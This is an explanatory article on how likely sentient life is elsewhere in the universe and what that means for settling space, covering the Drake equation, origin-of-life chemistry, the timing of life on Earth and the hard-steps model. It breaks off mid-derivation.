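# The likelihood of sentient life elsewhere in the universe and what it means for expanding into space

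## What is being asked, and over what region of space

Nobody has yet confirmed life anywhere other than Earth. Astrobiologists, who study how life begins and where it can persist, can defend estimates ranging from "common in every galaxy" to "nowhere else that telescopes can see". Whether humanity should try to settle other stars and eventually other galaxies, and how urgently, depends partly on the answer. So does whether people may alter nearby worlds such as Mars, or seed lifeless ones with organisms from Earth.

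Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, splits the case for settlement into two tests. A settlement has to improve on whatever would otherwise exist in that place, and it has to do more good than the same effort would do elsewhere. The first test depends heavily on what else lives or would live there. If a distant galaxy would otherwise stay empty, settlers add everything they create there. If another civilisation would fill it anyway, they add only the difference between their use of the place and the other civilisation's. On Mars, the comparison has to include any microbes living under the surface, since a colony could wipe them out.

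Sentient life means organisms that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. They need not be intelligent or build anything, so a fish is sentient if its injuries hurt. Baum places intrinsic value on subjective experience alone, because ecosystems and rocks cannot enjoy their own existence. On this view, a Mars with only microbes would have no intrinsic value. It would have a good deal on other views Baum describes, which give intrinsic value to flourishing ecosystems or even to undisturbed lifeless landscapes.

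### From a habitable planet to an expanding civilisation

The path runs from a habitable planet to life, complex life (large organisms with many specialised cells), sentient life and then technological civilisation (a society with at least roughly present human technology). The last stage is an expanding civilisation, which settles other star systems or galaxies and keeps spreading. The chance that a planet reaches this stage is the product of the chances of each step, given that the previous one has happened. Because no chance can exceed 1, a single very improbable step makes every later stage rare, however likely the other steps are. A single figure for "the probability of aliens" doesn't show which step is the least likely.

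Even the first link is poorly measured. NASA's Kepler space telescope observed more than 150,000 stars for four years, largely to count rocky planets at the right distance from Sun-like stars for liquid water. Published estimates of how common such planets are still range from under 1% to 50% or more, according to *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations* (2025). Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues explain why in *Why Estimating $\eta_\oplus$ is Difficult* (2025). Kepler detected planets by the slight dimming as they crossed their stars, and the team required three crossings, which takes at least two years for a planet with Earth's orbit. Most of the stars flickered more than the Sun does, and heat-related faults in the instrument produced false signals that repeated about every 372 days, close to the orbital period of a twin of Earth. A pointing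 failure in 2013 ended the observations before the team could collect the extra years of data it needed. For every later link, astronomers have only one known example, Earth.

The last link, expansion, also needs separate treatment, because the argument that limits how common expanding civilisations are doesn't apply to those that stay at home. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models something that spreads from galaxy to galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, with the earliest cases starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. In this model, one such origin per million galaxies would fill half the universe by today. Earth is evidently not in a filled region, which is some reason to think expanding civilisations are rarer than that. It is only limited evidence, because people could not have evolved in a region that had already been taken over. A million galaxies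 could each hold thousands of civilisations that stay at home and still look untouched.

Sentience may be far more common than technology. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years, and if some of the early ones could feel, sentience is nearly that old. Radio is little more than a century old, which is about one five-millionth of the time animals have existed. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, makes the related point that technology took about 4 billion years to appear here, most of Earth's history so far, so it could be rare even if life is common. Earth's history alone is not enough to estimate the ratio on other planets, and technology could in principle be more common than sentience if unfeeling machines spread widely after their makers were gone.

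### Four regions of very different size

The smallest region of interest is the Milky Way, which has about 300 billion stars, according to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). Beyond it, the limits depend on how far light can travel through expanding space. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates them under the standard cosmological model. Light that set out at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, is now 46.4 billion light-years from where it started, because the space behind it kept expanding. That distance is the radius of the observable universe, which contains roughly 400 billion galaxies.

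Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years, even with unlimited time. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those in the observable universe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field already lie outside it (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). Telescopes can still see them because their light left long ago.

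Slower travel shrinks the region further. A craft that averages a tenth of light speed can cover a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, which leaves about 20 million galaxies. Delay has a much smaller effect. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, one part in five billion of the volume. A civilisation that starts expanding now from anywhere within 33 billion light-years could reach some of the same galaxies as humanity, even if it could never reach Earth. One that started earlier could do so from farther away.

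These sizes depend on dark energy, whatever is driving the acceleration, staying constant, and recent measurements cast some doubt on that. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) reviews fits to a large survey of galaxy distances that favour a recent weakening of dark energy. In one model, the probability that the expansion eventually reverses is 93.8%, although it does not reverse in the best-fitting version of that model, and the calculation gives no date for the reversal. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) stresses that cosmologists still have to separate new physics from systematic error. For now, Ord's figures are the sensible ones to use, but the affectable universe could turn out to be a different size.

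The whole universe is larger than any of this, and possibly infinite. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) that infinity is a reasonable default, since there is no evidence that space has an edge or curves back on itself. In an infinite universe with similar conditions throughout, anything with a fixed chance above zero of happening on a planet happens on infinitely many. Sentient life has such a chance, since it has happened on Earth. The biologist Eugene Koonin concluded more generally in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* that every system physics permits arises in infinitely many copies.

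A finite but enormous universe gives nearly the same result. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, supposes that life starts when a chain of RNA, a molecule that can both store information and speed up reactions, assembles by pure chance. If the chain must be 40 units long, life starts on average about once per $10^{39}$ stars. The observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, so the expected number of origins in it is $10^{-17}$. But the whole universe may well have $10^{100}$ stars, if the burst of very fast expansion at its beginning lasted twice as long as it had to. That would give about $10^{61}$ origins, typically separated by several hundred thousand times the radius of the observable universe.

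On those numbers, other sentient beings almost surely exist, but nobody will ever meet them, compete with them or harm them, so they make no difference to either decision. A plan to settle distant galaxies depends on how common life and civilisations are within reach, and a plan to alter Mars depends on whether Mars itself has life.

### The Drake equation

The usual tool for estimating that density is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia. It gives $N$, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are detectable at a given time, as the product of seven factors:

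$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The values below are for illustration only.

- $R_*$, the number of suitable stars that form each year: 2
- $f_p$, the fraction of those stars with planets: 1
- $n_e$, the number of habitable planets per system that has planets: 0.2
- $f_l$, the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears: 0.1
- $f_i$, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves: 0.01
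- $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable: 0.5
- $L$, the number of years for which they stay detectable: 10,000

The first six factors multiply to 0.0002 new civilisations a year, or one every 5,000 years. Each civilisation lasts 10,000 years, so two exist at any time. The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* compares this calculation to estimating a university's enrolment from the number of new students each year and the length of a degree. Drake (2010) recalls that at Green Bank the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, which left $N$ about equal to $L$.

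If life appeared on one habitable planet in ten billion instead of one in ten, $N$ would fall to two billionths, and the Milky Way would almost certainly have no civilisation other than ours. Yet if other galaxies are similar, the 20 billion in the affectable universe would still hold about 40 civilisations at a time. There would be little hope of talking to them by radio, but anyone planning to settle other galaxies would have to take them into account.

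Current science rules out neither value for $f_l$. Sandberg and colleagues found that published estimates of $N$ range from 0.0003 to 100 million, which is one reason they use probability distributions instead of single guesses.

The equation also leaves out two things we need to know for the decisions. It has no factor for sentience, so a planet full of animals that feel but never build a transmitter adds nothing to $N$. It also counts only the civilisations detectable at one time. Crawford points out that the first six factors also determine how many have ever existed, which in the first example is about two million over ten billion years. If one of those two million had spread and lasted, the galaxy could be full today, whatever the average lifetime of the rest.

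### Fermi's question

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters that the three surviving lunch companions wrote in 1984 and found no sign that Fermi was arguing that aliens do not exist, though people often read the question that way. One companion, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. The stronger claim, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", comes from a 1975 paper by Michael Hart. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" seems not to have appeared in print until 1977.

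*Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, objects that Fermi's exact meaning hardly matters, because the silence needs explaining regardless of who first remarked on it. That is fair, but it helps to separate the fact from the puzzle. Sandberg and colleagues use the term "Fermi observation" for the fact that people see no sign of any civilisation but their own. Whether this is puzzling depends on how many civilisations one expected and how well anyone has looked. The observation also concerns technology, so it would be consistent with an ocean full of fish a hundred light-years away.

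### How evidence should change the odds

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses. The new odds of the first against the second are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the first is true and divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose life exists either on half of all habitable planets or on practically none besides Earth, and the two seem equally likely. Astronomers examine one habitable planet with an instrument that detects life 80% of the time when it is present, and they find nothing. If half of such planets have life, the chance of that result was 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.6. If practically none do, it was about 1. The odds that life is common therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.6:1, which lowers the probability from 50% to 37.5%. Finding nothing on ten such planets in a row would lower it to about 0.6%.

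Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses changes nothing. The existence of life on Earth may be evidence of this sort, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began, whether such planets are common or rare. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to treat it. Most other evidence does shift the odds, but only for some links of the chain and over a limited region:

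| Kind of evidence | Links it bears on | Where it comes from or applies |
|---|---|---|
| Planet surveys | Habitable planets | Nearby part of the Milky Way |
| Laboratory chemistry and samples | Life | Anywhere with similar chemistry |
| Timing of events on Earth | Life, complex life, technology | One planet |
| Comparative biology | Complex and sentient life | Many lineages on one planet |
| Searches for life | Life | Solar system and planets of nearby stars |
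| Searches for technology | Technological and expanding civilisations | Mostly the Milky Way, with some surveys of other galaxies |
| Probability models and expert surveys | Several links combined | Milky Way and observable universe |
| Reasoning from humanity's own existence | Mainly expanding civilisations | Observable universe and beyond |

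## Laboratory and sample evidence on how life begins

Chemists cannot rerun the event that produced life on Earth. *Will we ever know how life began?* (Scoles, 2026) points out that they may never find more than a plausible route. In any route for abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry, small building blocks have to form and join into chains. The chains then have to be copied, with occasional errors that later copies inherit, and related copies have to stay together in some kind of enclosure. Once copying works, natural selection can start, because some errors make a chain better at getting copied.

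Modern cells are a poor guide to how life began, because they need DNA to make proteins and proteins to copy DNA. Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026) describes the most popular solution to this problem. RNA can both store information and speed up reactions, so early life could have relied on RNA alone, with RNA molecules called ribozymes in place of today's protein enzymes. RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, or "letters": A, C, G and U. A pairs with U and C pairs with G, so each strand can serve as a template for a complementary strand, and copying that strand reproduces the original.

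The main rival theories to this "RNA world" start with a self-sustaining cycle of reactions among small molecules, with genetics coming later. Higgs (2026) writes in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* that chemists have had little success getting a complete cycle of that kind to run without enzymes. Most of the good experiments are about RNA.

### Building blocks

In the 1950s Stanley Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of gases meant to resemble the early atmosphere, producing organic molecules, including amino acids, the units of proteins. Nucleotides are harder to make, because each combines a base, a sugar and a phosphate. The traditional route to the sugar, ribose, starts from formaldehyde and gives a mixture containing only a little ribose. Borate minerals increase the proportion of ribose, although recent work suggests the main products may be sugars of the wrong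 shape. A newer route, which starts from cyanide and sulphur compounds, avoids making the sugar and the base separately, and related reactions yield amino acids and the fatty molecules of cell membranes.

Higgs rates the case for a natural supply of RNA as strong, but acknowledges that chemists still disagree about the reactions involved and that nobody knows how concentrated the ingredients were. *Detection of a four-carbon sugar in interstellar space* (2026) notes that chemists usually add ready-made sugars in their experiments, because forming them under plausible early-Earth conditions remains inefficient.

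Some of the organic molecules needed for life may have come from space. In 2023, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu, protected from the contamination by life on Earth that makes meteorites weaker evidence. *Abundant ammonia and nitrogen-rich soluble organic matter* (Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 33 amino acids in the sample, including 14 of the 20 that life on Earth uses in proteins, along with all five bases of DNA and RNA and a lot of ammonia. Other analyses have found the sugars ribose and glucose.

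None of this came from organisms. Many amino acids exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth builds proteins from the left-handed ones. In Bennu the two forms were about equally common wherever the team could measure them reliably. Nineteen of the amino acids play no part in proteins, and some are rare or unknown in biology. The nitrogen was far richer in its heavy isotope than nitrogen in organic matter on Earth, which points to an origin in the cold outer solar system or in the gas cloud that came before it. *Multiple formation pathways for amino acids in the early Solar System* (2026) reports carbon measurements suggesting that Bennu's glycine, the simplest amino acid, formed mostly in ice.

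So lifeless chemistry makes many of life's ingredients, and if life is rare, a general shortage of them is unlikely to be the reason. We learn much less from Bennu about the later steps toward life. According to Higgs, meteorites contain tiny amounts of the bases but essentially no complete nucleotides, let alone chains of them.

### Chains, and copying without enzymes

Joining nucleotides in water takes energy, so chemists first "activate" them by attaching a reactive group. Some experiments on clay surfaces seemed to produce chains of 40 nucleotides or more. Totani reports that these results have not proved reproducible, partly because clumps of short chains are easy to mistake for long ones. Recent experiments have conclusively produced chains of only about ten nucleotides, and the amounts fall quickly as the chains get longer.

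An existing chain can also be copied without an enzyme, to a limited extent. *Mg2+ Catalyzes Nonenzymatic RNA Primer Extension through a Concerted Outer-Sphere Mechanism* (2026) studies a system in which activated nucleotides first join in pairs. A pair then binds to the template beside a short starter strand, which grows by taking a nucleotide from the pair. Metal ions such as magnesium speed this up. *Toward stable replication of genomic information in pools of RNA molecules* (2025) gives the record as 12 nucleotides added to a starter strand, and mistakes are frequent. A mistake slows the next addition, so faulty copies are less likely to be finished. Still, Higgs finds no clear demonstration of enzyme-free copying that continues over several generations.

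Another obstacle is that a finished RNA copy sticks to its template. Separating the strands takes heat that would destroy longer RNA, and they rejoin within minutes, but copying takes hours or days. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025), in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, found a way around this by using three-letter pieces of RNA, called triplets, as the building blocks. Triplets coat the separated strands and stop them from rejoining.

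The team separated the strands in warm acid, neutralised the mixture and froze it at −7 °C. The ingredients collected in the liquid between the ice crystals, where a ribozyme joined the triplets together. After four rounds, each starting pair of 30-letter strands yielded about two new copies of one strand and one of the other. When the team began with random sequences instead, some short ones that copied well multiplied up to 60,000-fold. This is a simple kind of selection, but the researchers supplied the ribozyme, the triplets and the acid, and regularly added fresh mixture.

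### A ribozyme that makes copies of itself

The ribozymes in such experiments used to be 150 to 300 letters long, too long to copy themselves and very unlikely to have formed by chance. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a shorter one. They took about $10^{13}$ random RNA molecules and repeatedly kept those that could join pieces of RNA along a template. After eleven rounds, they had three unrelated ribozymes. They mutated the best of these, put it through seven more rounds and trimmed it to produce QT45, which is 45 letters long.

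Given all 64 possible triplets, QT45 made its own complementary strand with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days in ice. In a separate reaction, it made new QT45 from that complement with a similar yield, but this required specially chosen triplets and one ready-made six-letter piece. Under the team's standard conditions, half of the QT45 breaks down in about 117 days. At that rate, a third would break down in the 72 days it takes for about one template in 500 to produce a full copy.

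QT45 also copies inaccurately, getting about 94% of letters right, and only 10.9% of its full-length complementary strands were perfect. The team estimates from a model that working versions would shrink to under 0.5% of the population at this accuracy, compared with about 12% at the 97.4% accuracy another ribozyme has reached.

Higgs rates the evidence on RNA-copying ribozymes as "very strong". That seems generous for a molecule that decays much faster than it reproduces, though it is a fair judgement of what RNA can do in principle. Research on ribozymes that build RNA from single nucleotides, which may have been more readily available than triplets, is less advanced. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, note that no ribozyme can yet copy itself this way. The best one can sustain an evolving population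 of a different, smaller ribozyme.

### Enclosure

A ribozyme that copies RNA will copy any strand, including those that can't copy RNA themselves. In theory, these parasites take over a well-mixed pool and the copiers die out. Higgs describes a simulation in which copiers survive if they stay near their relatives and fewer than about 14% of copies are defective. Enclosing them in membranes lets them tolerate more errors. QT45 is still far from accurate enough, since 89% of its full-length complementary strands contain a mistake, although not every mistake is harmful.

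Fatty molecules readily form hollow bubbles in water, and these are the usual model for a protocell, a forerunner of the cell. Researchers have copied short stretches of RNA inside such bubbles, using activated nucleotides that seeped in. Others have watched copiers and parasites compete inside droplets of water in oil, but the copiers were protein enzymes and the droplets contained ready-made machinery for producing them. Nobody has yet combined a self-copying ribozyme with a compartment that grows and divides.

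No experiment has produced an evolving system from simple chemicals without help from researchers, who purify the ingredients, activate them and change the conditions at the right moment. A group at McMaster University in Canada is trying to replace some of that work with environmental changes. Its chamber, which Scoles describes, runs a drop of water through programmed cycles of temperature, rain, drying and light.

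### The odds of a random start

Suppose the first ribozyme had to form by chance. A chain of $n$ letters has $4^n$ possible sequences, so if exactly one works, the probability that a random chain will be that one is $4^{-n}$. Every ten extra letters make success about a million times less likely.

| Length in letters | Chance that a random chain is right | Random RNA needed to expect one success |
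|---|---|---|
| 20 | $9 \times 10^{-13}$ | 12 billionths of a gram |
| 45 | $8 \times 10^{-28}$ | 30 tonnes |
| 100 | $6 \times 10^{-61}$ | 40 million times the mass of the Sun |

The assumption that only one sequence works is far too strict. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in $10^{16}$ would fold into a ribozyme of QT45's type. That implies roughly $10^{11}$ working sequences of 45 letters and cuts the 30 tonnes to a quarter of a milligram. Ribozymes of other types may also work, since the team's small starting pool contained three unrelated ones.

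But these figures take a supply of 45-letter chains for granted. In Totani's model, letters join a chain one at a time at random, and long chains are extremely scarce. The number of stars needed to expect one origin of life is roughly

$$N_* = \frac{n! \times 4^n}{W \times C}$$

Here $n!$ (that is, $1 \times 2 \times 3 \times \dots \times n$) reflects the scarcity of long chains, and $W$ is the number of working sequences. $C$ is the number of nucleotides per planet, multiplied by the number of chain-building cycles and by the number of habitable planets per star. Totani estimates $C$ at about $5 \times 10^{32}$, assuming $10^{25}$ nucleotides and one cycle a year for 500 million years. If only one sequence works, life can be expected around a typical star only if the ribozyme has at most 21 letters. The limit rises to 27 letters for one origin per galaxy and 32 for one in the observable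 universe.

For a 45-letter ribozyme with one working sequence, the formula gives one origin of life per $3 \times 10^{50}$ stars. Allowing $10^{11}$ working sequences raises the rate to about one per $10^{39}$ stars, still far too low to expect even one origin among the $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe. But Totani also considers chains that keep growing over five cycles, with a fifth of them surviving each time. This one modest assumption about how long RNA lasts on clay raises the rate by 24 powers of ten, to about one per $2 \times 10^{15}$ stars. The observable universe would then have about five million origins of life, around 250,000 of them in the affectable universe.

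Selection before life could matter as much. Suppose enzyme-free copying preserved and multiplied useful 15-letter pieces, and a 45-letter ribozyme could form from three of them. Finding each piece would take about a billion ($4^{15}$) attempts, so the whole search would take about three billion instead of $10^{27}$. But each piece would have to spread before the ribozyme existed. Higgs thinks that early selection would have favoured durable or easily copied chains, and that it is unclear whether this would make ribozymes more or less common.

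The first ribozyme may also have performed a simpler task than copying. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome* (2026) suggests that it could have made nucleotides. Such a ribozyme could be shorter because it handles smaller molecules, but the paper cautions that even 40 to 50 letters might be too many to arise spontaneously.

### Why a pathway would not give a rate

If chemists completed a pathway, they would know that life can start that way, but not how many planets it starts on. That depends on how often the right ingredients meet in the right concentrations, how long the conditions last, and how many attempts fail. The supply of nucleotides alone is uncertain by many powers of ten. Totani's estimates for ponds on the early Earth run from $10^{20}$, if meteorites brought the bases, to $10^{27}$, if they formed locally. Laboratory yields don't help much in estimating how often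 life starts, because researchers choose conditions that work.

The calculation also covers only RNA. Higgs thinks alien life probably copies some kind of chain molecule, but not necessarily RNA, because many others seem able to fill the same role. The odds for life in general are therefore better than the odds for RNA, by an unknown amount.

If an evolving system appeared within a few years in a flask of unpurified chemicals, under conditions common on young planets, that would suggest life is probably widespread, since a planet has far more room and time than a flask. Current experiments are far from achieving this, and their results are compatible with life on most habitable planets or on almost none.

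### Is there a second origin on Earth?

There is no evidence that life began more than once on Earth. All known organisms appear to descend from a single common ancestor, which Totani treats as a mild argument against life starting easily. In his model, raising the RNA length needed to start life from 21 letters to 32 reduces the number of origins from one per star to one in the observable universe. Because the number is so sensitive to length, it would be a coincidence if the true length gave about one origin per planet. The expected number per planet is therefore probably either much more than one or much less. If it were much more, one might expect signs of several origins on Earth.

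The argument is weak, because later origins would have left few traces. Existing microbes would eat the ingredients, and an early separate form of life could have died out billions of years ago. Biologists could also have missed one that survived, since many of their surveys look for genes that all known life shares. An organism would count as independent only if it had a feature that is hard to explain by common descent, such as a different genetic molecule.

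Finding life on Earth that began independently of all known life would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily than known life is, because humans could exist even if life had begun here only once. If life started on average once per million habitable planets, and the planets were all alike, a planet where life had begun at least once would have only about a one-in-two-million chance of a second origin.

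## What the timing of events on Earth shows

We can't yet calculate from chemistry how often life starts, but Earth's history shows roughly how long it took here. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) dates the first oceans to 4.4 billion years ago and the oldest undisputed microfossils to nearly 3.5 billion years ago. Plants, and the animals that depend on them, may have only about 0.9 billion years left, because the brightening Sun will indirectly remove carbon dioxide from the air. Life therefore appeared within the first fifth of the time for which Earth will suit complex organisms. The simple argument is that life probably starts easily, because it started so early on the one planet we can check.

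Life's early start on Earth would not be surprising even if life were extremely rare, because evolution then took billions of years to produce observers. Suppose it always takes 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to observers. Since Earth has 0.9 billion habitable years left, life had to start here at least 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve in time. If life is extremely rare, then on the few such planets that produce observers, it is equally likely to have started at any point in the 1.6 billion years between the planet becoming habitable and that deadline. There is therefore a 44% chance that it started in the first 0.7 billion years.

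### How much depends on the starting assumptions

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, turned this into a calculation. They treat abiogenesis as a random process with a constant rate $\lambda$, much like radioactive decay. The probability that life has started within a time $t$ of a planet becoming habitable is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Let $\Delta t_1$ be the longest that life can have taken to appear on Earth, and $\Delta t_2$ the longest it could have taken and still led to people by now. Among planets where life started in time for observers, the fraction where it started as early as on Earth is

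$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}$$

This probability is close to 1 at high rates and levels off at $\Delta t_1 / \Delta t_2$ as the rate falls. If life does start on a planet despite long odds, it is about equally likely to start at any time in the available period, whether the odds against it were a thousand to one or a trillion to one. An early start can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most $\Delta t_2 / \Delta t_1$.

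With fairly optimistic values of 0.2 billion and 3 billion years, the factor is 15. It drops to 1.1 if the earliest good evidence of life is 3.2 billion years old and observers need at least 3.1 billion years to evolve. Spiegel and Turner reach 300 only by assuming that life appeared within 10 million years of Earth becoming habitable, and no direct evidence supports that assumption.

When the factors are this small, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the evidence. Three priors give very different probabilities that life needs more than a billion years on average to arise, using the optimistic timings and rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the evidence lowers this probability from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If every average waiting time is equally likely, it starts at 99.9% and stays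 above 99%. Spiegel and Turner prefer a prior that makes every order of magnitude equally likely, under which it falls from 50% to 12%.

Even their preferred prior needs a minimum rate for the origin of life, and nobody knows what it should be. If the minimum is about one origin in the observable universe, the same calculation gives a probability of roughly 40% that life needs more than a billion years to begin. Spiegel and Turner conclude that life's early start should encourage an enthusiast for alien life but not make them confident.

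They also side with the view that we can't infer anything about the rate at which life starts from the mere existence of life on Earth. Daniel Whitmire disputes this, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). In his view, we should ask how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew it existed, and that probability is higher if life starts easily.

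### Odds for a fast start

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long observers take to evolve. Kipping treats that time as unknown too, and compares two extremes: life typically starts much faster than the longest delay Earth's record allows, or much more slowly. The minimum odds in favour of a fast start come out as

$$\frac{T}{2t}$$

where $T$ is the full habitable span, 5.3 billion years, and $t$ is the time between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life.

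The formula follows from simple geometry. If life and intelligence are both slow, then on the rare planets where both appear in time, every pair of delays that adds up to less than $T$ is equally likely. These pairs fill a triangle of area $T^2/2$. Earth's record shows only that life began sometime during $t$, so the time intelligence took afterwards is uncertain by the same amount. The pairs that fit Earth therefore fill a square of area $t^2$, and the probability of a record like Earth's is $2t^2/T^2$. If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, the probability is $t/T$. Dividing this by the first probability gives $T/2t$.

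Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the result with newer evidence:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Longest delay after the oceans, in billions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.47 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures built by microbes, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
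| Carbon isotopes in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all known life | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and only the odds in the last row are that high. They stay fairly high under some different assumptions. If complex life has 1.8 billion years left, as a more recent estimate suggests, instead of 0.9 billion, the odds rise to 15 to 1. If life began on Mars and came to Earth on a meteorite, they are still about 9 to 1.

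Other changes to the model lower the odds more. Kipping treats the evolution of intelligence as a single random event. If it took several improbable events, the total number of events, including the origin of life, replaces the 2 in the formula. With five events in total, the odds of 13 to 1 shrink to about 5 to 1, so the "minimum" odds hold only for the one-event model.

The model also assumes that life could have started at any time in Earth's history. If the necessary chemistry lasted only for the first 500 million years, life had to start early or not at all, and the odds fall to a little over 2 to 1. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) simulates a more general case, in which an improbable step competes with a permanent dead end. Intelligence arises only in histories where the step came first, so observers find that the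 step happened quickly, however unlikely it was.

The odds also start from the assumption that a fast start and a slow one are equally likely. Someone who puts the odds at a thousand to one against a fast start, because RNA is hard to assemble by chance, should still put them at 77 to one against after accounting for the timing. The timing is also no stronger evidence against one origin per observable universe than against one per thousand planets, because it can't be used to distinguish slow from extremely slow.

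Finally, the calculation is about what would happen if Earth's history ran again. Kipping stresses that conditions like Earth's may be very rare. Spiegel and Turner add that if the rate varies between planets, observers will tend to live where it is unusually high, which makes Earth a poor guide to the average habitable planet.

### How secure is the date of 4.2 billion years?

The age in the last row comes from genes rather than rocks. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates when this ancestor, known as LUCA, lived. It uses a molecular clock, a method that estimates how long ago two lineages split by comparing their genes. Fossils and chemical traces of known age set the clock's speed.

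The team chose five pairs of genes that had already duplicated before LUCA, so LUCA appears twice in each pair's family tree, as do many of the later splits between species. The team required both appearances to have the same date, which let each fossil help date two points in a tree. Two versions of the clock gave ranges for LUCA's age of 4.18 to 4.33 and 4.09 to 4.32 billion years.

Dating LUCA with the clock requires extrapolating a long way, though. The youngest age the team allowed was 2.95 billion years, based on chemical signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. The oldest was 4.51 billion years, the age of the impact that formed the Moon and would have sterilised the Earth. Some earlier studies set a younger maximum age because they held that nothing could have survived a burst of asteroid impacts 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues dropped that limit because researchers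 now doubt how severe the burst was, or whether it happened.

Their combined range, allowing for more of the uncertainty, is 3.94 to 4.52 billion years. An age of 3.94 billion years would reduce Kipping's odds to about 6 to 1. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, a later clock study, allowed LUCA's first split to fall between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago, and 3.5 billion would bring the odds back to 3 to 1. But *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* puts the last common ancestor of bacteria at 3.5 to 4.0 billion years ago, and LUCA must be older than that ancestor.

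LUCA was also complex. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early immune system against viruses. If their date is right, all this evolved within roughly 200 million years of the first oceans. Either early evolution was very fast, or life began earlier somewhere else, or the date is too old. Until a different method confirms the date, I think odds of 3 to 1 are safer to use than 13 to 1.

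### What a second origin would add

Finding a second, independent origin of life would shift the odds much more than even a secure early date for life on Earth. Spiegel and Turner estimate the effect by assuming that Mars had half a billion years in which life could have started at the same rate as on Earth. If that rate is about one origin per galaxy, the chance that Mars also had life is about 5 in a trillion. If the rate is high, the chance is close to 1. The ratio between these two chances has no upper limit, unlike the factor from an early start, because observers can exist without a second origin.

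With the prior that Spiegel and Turner prefer, the discovery would cut the probability that life needs more than a billion years from 12% to about 1%. If the prior extended down to one origin per observable universe, the probability would still fall to about 1%, from 40% based on timing alone. However, the life would have to have started independently of ours. Meteorites carry rock between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes could share our ancestry, in which case they would be little evidence of how easily life starts.

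### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence appeared on Earth after a time similar to the lifetime of the Sun. This similarity is surprising because mutation and selection set the pace of evolution, while nuclear physics sets the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, people should have appeared when Earth was young. If it typically took about as long, the similarity would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts. It would then never appear on nearly all planets, and on the rare exceptions it would necessarily have evolved within the star's lifetime.

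Carter's model splits the path to intelligence into steps. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time is much longer than the planet stays habitable. If a step has a low rate $\lambda_1$, its chance of happening within time $t$ is approximately $\lambda_1 t$. For two steps in order, one adds up the chances over every moment $s$ at which the first might happen:

$$\int_0^t \lambda_1 \lambda_2 (t - s)\, ds = \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 t^2}{2}$$

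Repeating this for $n$ steps gives

$$P(t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

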